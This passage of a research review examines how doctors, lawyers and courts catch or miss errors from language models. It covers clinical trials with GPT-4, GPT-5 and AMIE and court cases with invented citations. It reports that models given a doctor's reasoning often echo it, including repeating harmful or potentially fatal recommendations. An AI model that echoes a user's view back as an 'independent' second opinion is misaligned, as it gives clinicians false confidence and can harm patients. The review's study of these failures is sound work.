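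In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors who are unsure seem to rely on advice whatever its source, which would make automation bias hard to correct with warnings about AI alone.

### Doctors and models working together

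Most trials give doctors a model's unaltered output, right or wrong, and test whether they do better with it. In the first well-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference of 2 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

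GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, an adjusted 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. The researchers were surprised that access to a more accurate source had hardly helped the physicians. The model's score comes from only three runs of the six cases, and the interval for the 16-point difference is 2 to 30 points.

The next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), covered management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. For example, a physician might biopsy a lung nodule immediately if the patient is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. The 92 physicians received information about five cases in stages, as they would in practice. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent and those without it 35.7 per cent, a difference of 6.5 points after adjustment. This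 time the model alone did no better than the physicians who used it.

Physicians with GPT-4 spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. Their answers were also longer, and adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. Physicians earned points for good decisions but lost none for bad ones, so copying a harmful suggestion would not have lowered their score. A separate rating found that 7.7 per cent of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5 per cent without it could have caused severe harm. GPT-4 seems to have helped these physicians think of more good options without making their answers safer.

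*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger benefit with a newer model, GPT-5. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, listed up to three diagnoses for complex cases. Those in the AI group first answered alone, then saw the model's suggestions and could revise their answers.

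| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*: management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues: kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scoring differs between the trials, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

In 178 cases in the kidney trial, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. The doctor corrected the answer in 85 cases and kept the wrong one in the other 93. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong suggestion or by rejecting a right one, and the second was much more common in this trial. Bentegeac and colleagues link the rejections to interviews in which physicians described filtering a chatbot's answers through their own reasoning. This habit protects against bad advice but also leads them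 to reject good advice that contradicts their first impression.

Only 1 of 69 correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. This may overstate how well doctors resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where the model was also right and so could not mislead the doctor. The cases were also so hard that doctors had few correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change.

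Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group answered only 25.4 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 37.2 per cent for the group that had no AI, although the groups had similar backgrounds. Doctors who knew help was coming may have put less effort into their first answers. If so, the rise from 25.4 to 57.5 per cent exaggerates the benefit, and the comparison between the two groups is more reliable.

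#### Heart patients and the errors that doctors reported

The cardiology trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 107 consecutive real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's test results, one with help from a version of Google's AMIE built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and one without. Subspecialists then compared the assessments without knowing which had been made with AMIE's help. The trial recorded errors as well as scores.

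| | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant errors | 24.3% of assessments | 13.1% |
| Important content missing | 37.4% | 17.8% |
| Preferred by the subspecialist | 32.7% | 46.7% |

The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5 per cent of cases, or about 7 of the 107. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. The cardiologists also described omissions. In one case, AMIE's output was that two measurements of the heart's pumping strength contradicted each other and that one must be an error. Both were accurate, and they differed because the patient had been treated between the tests. The cardiologist could see this in the chart, but AMIE had no access to the test dates.

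O'Sullivan and colleagues' data can't establish their conclusion that cardiologists identify most hallucinations. The 6.5 per cent figure includes only hallucinations that users noticed and reported, and no independent reader checked AMIE's reports for others. The finding that assisted assessments contained fewer errors is better supported, because blinded subspecialists judged the assessments. Assisted assessments could contain fewer errors even if the cardiologists overlooked many hallucinations, as long as AMIE prevented more errors than it introduced.

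The trial has other limits. Only nine cardiologists took part, all from Stanford, and the subspecialists who judged their work were at the centre where the researchers had adapted AMIE. No one in the trial met the patients or followed them up.

### Why the results differ

The results of the planted-error trial and the joint-performance trials appear to conflict on whether doctors trust models too much or too little. Much of the conflict comes from how often the advice was wrong, which affects whether deferring to the model raises or lowers a doctor's score. In the kidney trial, a doctor who copied GPT-5 every time would have scored 77.1 per cent, while doctors using their own judgement scored 57.5 per cent. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, a doctor who copied GPT-4o every time would have made a serious mistake in half of the cases.

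Neither trial shows what would happen at the error rates found in ordinary practice. Errors planted in half the cases are far more frequent than most doctors would encounter, and that frequency might make doctors suspicious or give them more chances to be misled. When errors are rare, doctors get little practice in spotting them.

The measured benefit of a model also depends on what else the comparison group can use. Goh and colleagues let both groups use the internet and medical references, which may have supplied some of what GPT-4 could offer. Bentegeac and colleagues mention their comparison group's lack of such resources as one likely reason for their positive result. A doctor who has these resources may therefore gain less from a model than the kidney trial suggests.

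The trials also differed in how physicians got the advice. Physicians in the 2024 trial had to write their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. Some of the 16-point gap may come from physicians writing worse prompts rather than rejecting good answers. In the kidney trial, every doctor in the AI group saw suggestions the researchers had already prepared, so the advice did not depend on the doctors' prompts.

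The scoring method explains some of the remaining gap between the model's and the doctors' scores. Goh and colleagues gave points for listing findings that support or oppose each diagnosis, as well as for the diagnosis itself. A model can fill in such a form thoroughly in seconds, whereas a doctor with an hour for six cases may leave out what seems obvious. The model's lead in score would then be larger than its lead in identifying the disease.

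Sánchez suggests that another cause is how easily a doctor can check the output. When software marks a spot on an image during a colonoscopy, the doctor can check it by looking at that spot again. A language model presents its diagnosis as a fluent argument, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making a diagnosis unaided. A doctor who could not solve the case alone may be unable to tell whether the model's diagnosis is right. This would explain why doctors can both reject such advice when it is right and accept it when it is wrong, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

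Training may help physicians use a model's good advice. In an earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4 per cent with a model and 42.6 per cent without it. This gain was much larger than the one Goh and colleagues found among physicians with no special training. Trained physicians can evidently benefit greatly from a model and still do worse when its advice is wrong.

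### Whether the doctor or the model answers first

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the model assesses a case first. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a partner in diagnosis. After the doctor and the model had each assessed the case, the model produced a table showing where the two assessments matched and differed, with comments on each diagnosis. In one arm, the doctor saw the model's answer before starting. In the other, the doctor answered using conventional resources, pasted that answer into the system and then read the model's assessment. Seventy US physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, on the same six cases that Goh and colleagues had used.

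| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, model as second opinion | 82% |
| Model first, then doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The first row shows the initial answers of the same doctors as the second row, before they had a chance to revise them. A second look may improve an answer even without a model, so some of the 7-point gain may not be due to the model.

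The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that affect care most directly. Among doctors who answered first, these scores rose in 52 cases after they read the model's opinion and fell in 12. The researchers call the trial exploratory. As in the kidney trial, the results favour the model-first order because the model was usually right on these cases and doctors gained by starting from its answer.

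The transcripts showed that the model's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answer and answer independently. They sampled 29 cases from each arm for an analysis they had not planned in advance. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first. The corresponding figures for next steps were 52 and 24 per cent.

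A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion learns something if the colleague agrees, because the colleague might have disagreed. If a model repeats what it has just read, the doctor learns nothing from its agreement but may still feel more certain. Almost all participants in both arms said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

#### How much a doctor's opinion can steer a model

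Lopez and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale, without live doctors. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 versions of eight models. They gave each model each case alone first, then with either an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis, or misleading reasoning, which left it out.

The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert's reasoning, partly because they copied the answer from it. When given misleading reasoning, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the drop varied widely by model. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without extended reasoning, between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The copying in Everett and colleagues' trial may therefore be less common with stronger models.

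Copying becomes dangerous when a doctor proposes a harmful step, because the model's second opinion then confirms the mistake. Lopez and colleagues put harmful recommendations into the misleading reasoning, and clinicians rated how much damage each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the recommendations that could lead to death, compared with 25.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 11.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings.

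They also tried two remedies. In the three models they tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. The second remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average rate of repeated life-threatening recommendations from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent, but it multiplies the computing required and might remove sound but unusual suggestions.

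Hiding the doctor's opinion from the model would be simpler in principle, but it is difficult in a hospital because a patient's record is full of earlier doctors' opinions. For example, a model that reads a referral letter headed "suspected pneumonia" already has a suggested diagnosis.

### Signals that tell a doctor when to doubt

Another design helps the doctor decide which answers to question. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language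 models from different families.

The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be trivial or substantial. Because the trial tested the two cues together, it can't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the traffic light.

The traffic light gives other models part of the doctor's job of checking answers, which works when those models detect the error. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for a second model to detect than errors that models make naturally, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. In that case the light would be green, and a doctor who had learned to trust it would be less likely to check the answer. A hospital would need to know how often the light is green for wrong answers before relying on it.

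### Delayed sign-off and automatic warnings

In the trials so far, the doctor and the model work on a case at the same time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), that works on the case before the doctor does. It questions the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then sends a primary care physician a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The physician edits these and decides what the patient will receive.

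In a simulated trial with 60 scenarios, the researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same restrictions. g-AMIE took better histories and wrote better summaries, and the final decisions, made after a physician's review, were also better. The clinicians had no experience of working this way, so the comparison probably underestimates them.

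Delayed sign-off guarantees that a doctor sees the advice before the patient does, and lets the doctor choose a quiet moment to read it. But it protects better against wrong advice than against a poor interview, because the doctor has not met the patient. If the system never asked about thoughts of self-harm, for example, a well-written summary may not reveal the omission.

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, a model checks the clinicians' work instead. Clinicians see patients and enter notes as usual, while a model from OpenAI reads the notes in the background. It shows a green, yellow or red signal and interrupts the clinician only for red. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16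 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

This is stronger evidence of practical value than a test on written cases, because it involved real patients and busy clinicians. But OpenAI helped run the study of its own model. The reviewers judged care from written records, so a system that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. Patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. Penda also trained its staff and encouraged them to act on the warnings, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

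When a model is used to warn clinicians, its false statements do less damage because the clinician has already formed a view. The main risk is that the model fails to give a warning. The evidence on this risk comes from systems other than language models. Sánchez reports a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them, apparently because the absence of a warning reassured them.

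Individual clinicians also can't see how often a warning system fails. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Even a doctor who reviews each case carefully can't calculate these rates without results collected from many patients.

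### Loss of skill

All these arrangements assume that the reviewer can do the work without the model. If regular use weakens that ability, doctors may become worse at catching errors as they rely on the model more.

The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy rather than language models. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study looked only at examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

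The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the centres may have kept the software for more difficult examinations. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. But the 6-point drop is large enough to matter to patients, since a missed adenoma is not removed.

A clinic where the software always works may still find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors become worse at finding them without it. In a separate randomised trial that Sánchez describes, similar software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent while it was in use. The loss of skill would matter if the software failed or a doctor moved to a clinic without it.

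Skill loss from using language models remains a hypothesis. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no direct evidence beyond the colonoscopy study, though as a single reviewer he may have missed some. The weak first answers in the kidney trial might reflect reduced effort, but those doctors had used the tool for only a few cases, so the trial can't show whether their skills declined over time. To measure such a decline, researchers would have to test doctors without a model before they start using one and again after months of routine use. They would also have to include young doctors who have never worked without a model, since someone who never learned a skill can't show a decline in it.

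## How well lawyers and courts catch a model's errors

A doctor who reviews a model's draft is often the last person to check it before it affects a patient. A court filing has more readers. One lawyer drafts it with a model's help, a senior lawyer may review it, the opposing side reads it to attack it, and the judge and court staff read it before the judge rules. An invented case has to get past all of them to influence the decision. Court records show failures at each of these stages, but also many errors that a later reader caught.

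### From the draft to the judge's desk

The best-known case of a drafter missing a model's errors is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), from a time when few lawyers knew that a chatbot could invent a case. A Manhattan lawyer filed a brief written largely by ChatGPT, and the judge found it full of "bogus judicial decisions" and bogus quotes, according to Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024).

Even when a reviewer catches a model's errors, the review can fail if no one checks the corrections. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a personal injury case in Louisiana in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, written with Anthropic's Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were missing from the cited rulings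 or misrepresented them.

A second lawyer adds little protection if each assumes the other has checked. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, used Google's Bard to find three cases for his own motion and sent them to his attorney, who filed them. None of the cases existed, and the two men had misunderstood who was supposed to verify them, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Another of Cohen's lawyers found the error and told the court. Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* reports that in May 2025 a California court sanctioned the large firm K&L Gates for not checking AI-generated material from a co-counsel, even after the judge had flagged errors in the text. The Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical, according to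 Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

Opponents catch some of the errors that drafters miss. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 decision of the High Court of England and Wales, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a claim against a London council, and the council's lawyers raised the problem when they could not find them. In a Wisconsin appeal in Charlotin's database, a credit union pointed out that its opponent, who had no lawyer, had cited nonexistent cases. She replied with eight new citations, and the court could not find four of them. But an opponent may be just as careless. Blaze News describes a 2025 Mississippi case in which both sides cited nonexistent cases.

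The court's own staff are the last check before a ruling. In a 2024 Australian family case, the judge and the judge's associate found fabricated or misdescribed citations in a list of 24 authorities from a litigant without a lawyer. Such checks take time that many courts lack. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* notes that a shortage of US federal judges had already caused backlogs.

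### Errors in a judge's own order

In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and the judge's chambers issued it without the usual review.

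The order mentioned eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint. It referred to declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case, and quoted text that the law does not contain. *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a partisan PJ Media column, quotes these details from the appeal court's opinion. The state's lawyers noticed the errors and Wingate replaced the order, but the new version cited a ruling that does not exist, according to *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026). A longer-lasting injunction in August incorporated the faulty replacement.

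On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, overturned the injunction and sent the case to a different judge, both because of the invented material and because it found Wingate's legal analysis badly wrong. Wingate had maintained that the errors were "clerical" and did not affect his core reasoning, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one appeal judge asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not influenced the decision. An outsider can hardly tell, because a written order does not show which of its statements the judge relied on.

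A model's errors can reach a court order even when the model is used only for preparatory work. Koenecke and colleagues distinguish tasks, such as summarising material for a judge, from judgments, such as deciding who is liable. Wingate's clerk used Perplexity for a task, synthesising information from the court's file, but the false facts still ended up in an order that took effect at once. A false statement in a lawyer's brief, by contrast, has no effect unless the judge accepts it.

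At least two other judges have issued orders like Wingate's. One, also a federal judge, admitted to the US Senate that staff had used AI to prepare an order that contained errors and had not gone through the normal review. Dechert adds that an Oklahoma judge, whose order cited two cases that do not exist, told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research.

### What the number of discovered cases shows

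Charlotin's database, the main count of these failures, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Blaze News put the worldwide total at about 1,800 during 2026. The latest detailed count, by the legal software company Vaquill, covers the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them, or 39 per cent. About 20 entries named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, which leaves roughly 885, or 59 per cent, for people representing themselves.

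The total has grown quickly. The Fifth Circuit cited Charlotin's figure of 239 cases involving US lawyers on 18 February 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Vaquill's figure eight months later was more than twice as high, although the two counts may use different definitions. Yet the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers may be checking more carefully, models may be inventing fewer cases, or judges may have stopped writing about errors that no longer surprise them.

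None of these figures is an error rate. To calculate one, a researcher would need to know how many filings people prepare with AI and how many errors nobody finds. The same number of recorded cases could come from very different situations, as this invented example shows.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with a model | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share containing a serious error | 2% | 0.5% |
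| Filings containing a serious error | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of these that a court discovers and records | 50% | 10% |
| Cases in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Filings with an undiscovered error | 500 | 4,500 |

Likewise, the split between lawyers and people representing themselves can't show which group makes more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

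The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented citations made up 53 per cent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. A clerk can identify an invented case in minutes because a search for it finds nothing, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was misrepresented. Misrepresentations may therefore make up a larger share of all errors than of discovered ones.

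Not every recorded error leads to a wrong decision. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In the Louisiana case, the judge fined the lawyer but granted part of his motion.

### Trials with law students

Controlled trials avoid the problem of undiscovered cases because researchers know who used a model and can examine all the work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

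Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools in autumn 2024. One was OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and drafts from them. The 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI, as Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) describes. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract. These are the results in LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which covers the preprint:

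| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six tasks | about 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Reduction in time, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | 11 | 3 |

Students using Vincent AI produced no more hallucinations than students without AI. Each tool was used for at most 254 pieces of work, so there were about four hallucinations per 100 pieces with o1-preview and about one with Vincent AI. With numbers this small, chance could explain the difference between the tools. Most of the gain in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed.

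The trial did not measure how well the students caught errors, because the graders saw only finished work. The three hallucinations with Vincent AI might be all that the tool produced, or the students might have removed thirty others. A law firm would need to know whether the result reflected a reliable tool or good reviewing by the students.

A newer trial by Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues comes closer to testing how people review a model's work. About 100 students wrote a first memo summarising the legal rule in an unfamiliar area of property law from five supplied sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the memos written with Gemini were 50 to 70 per cent better than the others. The Gemini group also did better on the next memo, which everyone wrote without AI.

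Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Students with good drafts apparently accepted changes they should have rejected, much as doctors in the medical trials accepted wrong advice.

The result is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Grades contain some luck, so the highest-scoring memos would tend to score lower the second time even if their quality had not changed. Nobody revised without AI, so the harm might also have come from rushing. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design, and none of the tasks involved finding planted errors. Neither trial therefore measured how often law students catch errors, let alone practising lawyers.

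### The time that checking takes

A lawyer who checks everything a model writes may save no time by using it. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need for checking grows along with the gain in efficiency, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. The underlying condition is simple. A tool saves time only if

T(hand) − T(tool) > V

Here T(hand) is the time the task takes without the tool, T(tool) is the time needed to produce a draft with it, and V is the checking time that the tool adds. The times in these two examples are invented:

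| | Letter based on the lawyer's own meeting notes | Research memo citing 25 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 60 minutes | 540 minutes |
| Time to draft with the tool | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Drafting time saved | 50 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Checking time added | 15 minutes | 525 minutes |
| Result | 35 minutes saved | 45 minutes lost |

The letter is quick to check because the lawyer attended the meeting and has the notes. For the memo, the lawyer has to read 25 unfamiliar cases at 15 minutes each and spend another 150 minutes looking for contrary cases the tool may have left out. The tool seemed to save time mostly on searching and reading, which the lawyer still has to do.

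The condition does not prove Yuvaraj's stronger claim that a faster tool requires more checking, because checking time depends on how many statements a draft contains and how hard each is to verify. Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that he has no data on how long checking takes and that lawyers have always had to check the work of junior colleagues.

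The students' time savings are some evidence against the claim, since their times included any checking they did. But they had no client and faced no penalty for a false citation. If they checked less than a careful lawyer would, part of the time they saved came from skipping checks.

#### What automated checks can and cannot find

Software can speed up checking by looking up each citation in a legal database and comparing each quotation with the text of the ruling. If this saved three minutes per case, checking the memo would take 450 minutes instead of 525, and the tool would save half an hour overall. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* claims that linked citations often let lawyers review a source in seconds. Clio sells Vincent AI, so it has an interest in making this claim. A few seconds is enough to confirm that a case exists, but not to understand it.

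Clio also concedes that with retrieval the main risk shifts from invented authorities to real ones that the tool misdescribes or misapplies. Checking that a cited case exists would not reveal these errors. In *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), a US appeal court threw out a brief that cited two invented cases and misrepresented thirteen real ones, according to Charlotin's database. A lookup would have flagged only the two invented cases. It would also miss almost half of the US errors that Legal Reader describes. Comparing quotations with the cited sources would find many of the errors that a lookup misses, but not the 26 per cent that misrepresent real cases.

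A language model can compare a brief's description of a case with the ruling, but it may misread the ruling too. Asking a general chatbot about a citation is less reliable. Midwest Frontier AI reports that Google's AI summaries can describe a nonexistent case when given only its citation, even when the search results include a court order criticising a lawyer for citing that case.

These checks also miss omissions. A lawyer who replied to the Slaw critique wrote that checking is as much about what a model leaves out as about what it includes. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj also considered automated checks and concluded that they do not remove the burden of checking. He is right that a lawyer still has to read to catch misdescribed cases and omissions, but software can do most of the checking for invented cases and false quotations.

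### Opponents, public records and appeals

If a brief leaves out a decision that hurts its argument, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to find it and show it to the judge. Clinics have no such check, because nobody there is paid to search for a diagnosis that the doctor and the model both missed. Court filings are also usually public, so researchers such as Charlotin can study the errors in them later, whereas patients' records are confidential.

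*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that the threat of penalties also keeps lawyers checking, because being penalized would be worse for them than doing the check. Judge Anna Manasco, in a case involving four nonexistent citations from ChatGPT, called the errors "proof positive" that sanctions had been insufficient. But judges see the lawyers who failed to check and have no reason to notice those who did, so the hundreds of recorded cases show that penalties do not deter everyone, but not how many lawyers they deter.

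These protections work best when both sides have good lawyers. A tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to discover that a landlord's brief misdescribes a precedent. Checking also costs money, even for the side that did nothing wrong. In one case, lawyers opposing a person without a lawyer won a ruling for more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

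Unlike many medical errors, legal errors can be corrected on appeal, but appeals are slow. In the Mississippi case, 15 months passed between the first faulty order and the appeal court's ruling, and the law remained blocked throughout. Wingate also removed the original order from the court's public record and refused to restore it, so the appeal court had to rely on a copy from the state.

### Contracts and advice

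Much of what lawyers write never reaches a court. The other party to a contract reads it, but has different incentives from an opponent in court. Suppose a model drafts a supply contract and leaves out the buyer's right to cancel if deliveries are late. The supplier's lawyer may notice and say nothing, because the omission helps the supplier. The buyer may discover it only years later, when it wants to cancel.

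There is little evidence on contracts. The only contract task in Schwarcz and colleagues' trial was drafting a confidentiality agreement, and neither tool improved the quality of the drafts. Slaw's critic complains that Yuvaraj's 28-page paper gives only one paragraph to lawyers who never go to court. The time condition still applies to these lawyers' work, but they are less likely to be caught if they skip the checking, so the apparent time saving is more tempting.

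Often only the client reads legal advice, and the client may lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Yuvaraj expects negligence claims over advice that contains a model's mistakes, and cites the consulting firm Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with alleged AI errors. A client can make such a claim only after discovering the mistake.

People who ask a chatbot directly have even less protection. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal advice, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. Comparing models offers limited protection if they share a mistake, and strangers online do not have a lawyer's duties or an opponent's motive to find errors. Most accounts did not mention checking,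 though some people may have checked without saying so, and those who post on Reddit may not be typical.

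## How accuracy, metrics and human review affect one another

A reviewer who corrects some of a model's errors may also spoil some of its correct answers. Whether review helps depends on how often each happens and on how often the model was wrong to begin with. A simple formula, made up here for illustration, shows how these rates combine. Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong answers is

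e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. The total is lower than e only if

e > f / (d + f)

The table assumes that reviewers make 2 per cent of correct answers wrong. The detection rate of 15.8 per cent is for junior clinicians reading medical information generated by GPT-4o, and the other figures are invented.

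| Model's error rate | Detection rate | Error rate after review | Review helps if the model's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 50% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 4% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 11.2% |

A reviewer who catches half the errors helps with the weaker model but adds almost nothing with the better one. A reviewer who catches errors at the junior clinicians' rate makes both models' output worse.

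Researchers rarely measure f, and it may be well above 2 per cent. In the kidney trial, doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis when GPT-5 had the right one. If GPT-5's answers had been drafts for the doctors to approve, each of these cases would count as a spoiled answer. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. Reviewing a legal memo that cites many cases can take as much time as the tool saved.

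### Counting harm instead of errors

The formula counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose as one error each. Suppose that a severe error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, and that two reviewers each read 1,000 answers from different models. Reviewer A checks the better model, which makes 40 errors, and catches only 6 of them, but 3 of those 6 are severe. Reviewer B checks the weaker model, which makes 100 errors, and catches 50 of them, all minor. Reviewer B also changes 18 answers from right to wrong, and 2 of those become dangerous.

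| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before → after review | 40 → 53 | 100 → 68 |
| Severe errors before → after | 4 → 1 | 10 → 12 |
| Total harm before → after | 436 → 152 | 1,090 → 1,256 |

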